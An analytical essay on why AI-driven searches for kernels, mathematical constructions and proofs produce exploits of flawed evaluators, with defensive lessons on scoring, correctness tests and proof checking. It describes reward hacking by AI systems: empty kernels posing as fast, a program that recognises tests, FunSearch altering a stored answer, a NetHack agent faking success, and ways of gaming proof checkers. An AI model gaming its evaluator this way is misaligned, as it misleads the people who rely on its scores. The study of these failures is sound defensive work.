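An evaluator that scores kernels on speed has to reject incorrect ones outright, not just subtract a penalty for wrong output. No pair of cases isolates the effect of checking correctness before speed, but arithmetic shows how the order can matter. Suppose an evaluator subtracts 50 points from a kernel's speedup if its output is wrong. A correct kernel with a speedup of 1.5 scores 1.5, while an empty one with an apparent speedup of 100 scores 50. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because there is no fixed limit on how fast an empty program can appear.

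A penalty is enough when the rest of the score has a limit, as in TensorGame, with its maximum of 125 moves.

One mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study needed a similar arrangement for a problem about slicing edges with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. The number of hyperplanes alone gave the search almost no guidance. The mathematician suggested giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but worried that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The AlphaEvolve team proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could move through incomplete answers toward a complete one while still giving priority to complete answers.

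Putting correctness before speed matters, but it can't make up for an unreliable correctness test. The CUDA Engineer put correctness first and still accepted many wrong kernels, because its test had loopholes. AlphaDev added its rewards for correctness and speed together, and its sorting routines for short inputs were correct because the test covered every relative order of the inputs.

### Measuring the right thing

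The triangle problem is the cleanest comparison because Georgiev and colleagues kept the same system, problem and people, and changed only how the evaluator filled the gaps between valid graphs. The score had been better than is mathematically possible, and after the change it matched the correct answer. It is hard to find an explanation other than the evaluator, though this is a single problem, and the mathematicians could recognise the error because they already knew the exact curve.

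A search in algebraic geometry had a similar flaw with even simpler candidates. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) concerns blow-ups, operations that geometers repeat to remove a shape's singular points, the points where it isn't smooth. To show that the process ends, geometers look for a rank that keeps falling and can't fall forever. AlphaEvolve had to write a function that computed such a rank from a fixed list of measurements.

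The list of measurements included a count of certain objects the process had created so far. A function that simply decreases as this count rises can fall steadily whether or not the singular points are improving. AlphaEvolve exploited this kind of signal in the first few runs. Revising the measurements and the scoring until they matched the mathematical goal took more time than any other part of the project.

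The same property accounts for most of Sakana's largest advertised gains, which came from flawed tasks. For example, one task's answer never changed, and another had a needlessly slow baseline. Better correctness tests would not have removed the gain reported on either task.

### Rechecking by outsiders

Outside checks affect how long an error lasts, though not what a search finds. Sakana apologised within days of its announcement because outsiders could run the kernels. Nobody outside Google can repeat the scheduling measurements, so confidence in that result has to come from the published function, the description of the tests and the later use in real data centres.

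The benefits and risks of publishing an evaluator depend on what it checks. Wang and colleagues release HorizonMath's verifiers, and contrast this with FrontierMath's open problems, whose verifiers are available only to people who pay for access. Publication does little harm when the verifier checks a construction, since knowing the test doesn't make it easier to fake an object with every required property. But when it checks a numerical match, anyone with the published code can compute more digits and fit a formula to them, so the five-figure limit in the prompt protects much less.

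### How much freedom candidates have

A rival explanation is that AlphaTensor was safe because its candidates were only vectors, while the CUDA Engineer failed because it allowed arbitrary code. Similarly, FunSearch's Alexander Novikov told Dharna and colleagues that asking a language model for code and then running that code to judge it is probably more open to exploits than evolving restricted objects.

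Allowing candidates to be programs gives them more ways to exploit an evaluator. A list of coefficients does the same arithmetic on every input, while a program can recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere, as GPT-5.5's ReLU program did. Sampled tests are therefore weaker checks on programs, which also have a chance to tamper with the evaluation.

But FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also searched among programs, and their best mathematical results have held up. Those programs only produced lists of points or coefficients, which people could check without running the programs. In a kernel search, the program itself is the result. The freedom allowed to candidates explains a lot about tampering but very little about mistaken scores. Restricting candidates didn't help with the triangle graphs, the crowded polygons or the ranking functions, because the evaluator measured the wrong thing.

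### Search pressure

The strength of the search is a second rival explanation. Suppose one candidate in a million is an exploit. The chance that N independent candidates include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 2,000,000 | 86% |

FunSearch needed about two million programs to find its full list of 3,003 vectors. An evaluator that looks safe after a thousand trials may be almost certain to fail in a run that long.

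Selection makes exploits more common, because once an exploit has the highest score, the system copies it into later prompts. An exploit that first appeared in one program in a million might then appear in half of the programs written from those prompts. Graded scores can also lead a search towards an exploit in small steps, so that finding it doesn't depend on a single lucky guess. AlphaEvolve, for example, moved the corners of a polygon closer and closer together.

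The difficulty of the real task matters as much as the frequency of exploits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracks the share of accepted answers that are exploits,

q = p_H ÷ (p_G + p_H),

where p_G is the probability of a genuine solution and p_H the probability of an exploit. Keep p_H at one in a million. If genuine solutions turn up once in a thousand tries, exploits make up 0.1% of what the evaluator accepts. If they turn up once in ten million, exploits make up 91%. The evaluator and its flaw are identical in both cases. A leak that hardly matters on an exercise can dominate the search for a new record, and *Checking the Checkers* similarly finds that exploits succeed most readily when honest rewards are scarce.

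Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which a better search exposed an old flaw in the evaluator. In the computer game *NetHack*, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in a dungeon. Earlier methods often failed. A new method, which used a language model to judge progress and guide exploration, was scored as succeeding 40% of the time because the agent had learned to trigger false successes. It stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make every nearby creature change its appearance at random. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the evaluator recorded a success. Earlier algorithms tested in that environment had not found this flaw.

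Search strength doesn't explain the contrast between DeepMind's results and Sakana's. The CUDA Engineer evolved only about 40 kernels per task, yet 23% of its fastest kernels failed the stricter retest by Wiedemann and colleagues. If a wrong kernel that passes the harness always looks fastest, such kernels need to make up only about one in 150 to produce that rate. The exploits must have been common enough for a small search to find. Flip-graph programs take 100 million steps in minutes but produce no false algorithms, because every step preserves correctness. More searching finds more exploits only if the evaluator accepts some.

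Finding anything still requires a strong search, as AlphaTensor showed when it failed without its synthetic demonstrations. Information from people can matter as much. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points. A set is Nikodym if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. On its own, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. After they told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, it soon found sets that did.

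### Review and selective reporting

How carefully researchers checked their results explains much of what reached the public. Georgiev and colleagues' evaluators also had loopholes, but they noticed impossible scores and fixed the scoring code before publishing. Sakana published a 150-fold speedup that a short calculation about the GPU would have ruled out. If Sakana had done that calculation, it might have published a sound paper that mentioned the exploit only briefly.

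Whether an evaluator was reviewed explains less about why exploits arise. In the AlphaEvolve study, a second AI agent looked for common loopholes before each search. It caught many, but others still appeared during the runs. One participant said that often, when a search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". Participants responded by running short trials, inspecting the results and restarting with a better evaluator. They could do this because they knew their subjects well enough to doubt a good score.

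Selective reporting is harder to rule out. A paper that mentions no exploits may come from a team that found and fixed several. Novikov's examples from FunSearch appeared in Dharna and colleagues' collection in August 2026, more than two years after FunSearch was announced. The participants in the AlphaEvolve study have published several papers, whose finished constructions come from a process in which exploits were frequent. Unusually, Georgiev and colleagues set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly.

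This makes any comparison of failure rates unfair to Sakana. Outsiders could count the bad kernels among the more than 17,000 that Sakana released, but they can't do the same for the candidates behind AlphaEvolve's attention kernel. The evidence therefore can't show that Google's searches produced fewer exploits than Sakana's. The bias doesn't affect results that outsiders can check exactly, such as FunSearch's 512-point cap set, which is valid no matter how many failed candidates the team discarded.

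### One process, two kinds of surprise

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues collect 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems and argue that discoveries and exploits come from the same optimisation process, which "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". If so, neither a high score nor the surprise it causes can show whether a search has found a discovery or an exploit.

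FunSearch supports the thesis because the same loop that built the record cap set also altered a stored answer in memory when another task allowed it. The triangle problem supports it too, since one change to the evaluator led to a correct result instead of a false success.

Another of the 26 accounts shows why surprise is a poor guide. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that combined lasers, crystals and other parts into virtual optics experiments and looked for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. He thought the parts he allowed could produce entanglement in at most nine dimensions, but the program found a way to reach ten. After days of discussion, he and his supervisor realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that nobody had applied to this kind of entanglement.

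A score that seems impossible is a reason to check the limit it exceeds as well as the candidate. Krenn's result and Sakana's 150-fold speedup both exceeded a limit. The limit in Krenn's case depended on an assumption about how the crystals would be used, while the one in Sakana's case depends on how many operations the GPU can do per second.

A disappointing score can expose a human error in the same way. Georgiev and colleagues studied an inequality about polynomials and believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made it true. AlphaEvolve couldn't find polynomials that ruled out all the other pairs. For polynomials of degree five, one boundary the mathematicians expected at 0.6 came out at about 0.543. They had overlooked the problem's condition that the polynomial's roots sum to zero. Another mathematician has since proved the corrected inequality.

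However, a kernel that never writes its output may be an ordinary programming mistake that resembles a discovery only in that selection favors both. Some exploits also appear without any search. GPT-5.5 wrote its ReLU program in one of five attempts, with no feedback from the evaluator.

Earlier training may explain such cases. *Checking the Checkers* describes six models first trained on worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained exploits. Two of the six began exploiting their evaluator within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the others did so little or not at all. Training can thus instil a behaviour that appears later in a different setting.

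We can't tell from the 26 accounts how common exploits are, because Dharna and colleagues chose them for being surprising. We also can't use the thesis to predict which searches will go wrong. The difference between AlphaTensor and the CUDA Engineer was that AlphaTensor's game never scored an incorrect algorithm above a correct one, not that its optimiser was better at recognising insight.

### Proof checkers as evaluators

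A formal proof checker is as exact as an evaluator can be. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that the proof checker Lean accepts. Lean tests every step against fixed logical rules, so the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any further assumptions the proof declares. Lean can list those assumptions, and anyone can rerun the check. The check's reliability doesn't depend on the proof's length or how an AI found it.

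Dharna and colleagues warn that a search can exploit a proof checker. It might find a bug in the software or add an extra axiom to a proof. Checking the proof with a second, independent program reduces the risk from bugs, and reading the list of axioms reveals any extra ones.

The formal statement may still differ from the intended one. In a unique game, each variable takes one of k values, and each constraint links two variables so that any value of one allows exactly one value of the other. The Unique Games Conjecture is that, when k is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some choice of values satisfies nearly all the constraints from games in which every choice satisfies very few, however strictly one defines "nearly all" and "very few".

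To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one gives a fast procedure that translates every problem in the class NP into it. If the formal definition left out the word "fast", the procedure could solve the original problem by brute force and output one of two games prepared in advance, depending on the answer. The theorem would then be trivial, and Lean would correctly accept its proof. Leaving out the condition "exactly one value" would be just as serious, because the resulting statement already follows from theorems proved in the 1990s.

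Nothing suggests that OpenAI's version has either fault, but Lean can't rule them out, because both faulty statements are valid theorems. To check for these faults, people have to read the definitions, which are much shorter than the proof.

They can also test formal definitions, much as Veit proposes for kernels. If some choice of values satisfies every constraint in a unique game, the game is easy to solve. A solver can pick a value for one variable, follow the constraints to connected variables, and try another value if they conflict. A formal definition should therefore not make this fully satisfiable version NP-hard unless P = NP, but both faulty definitions would.
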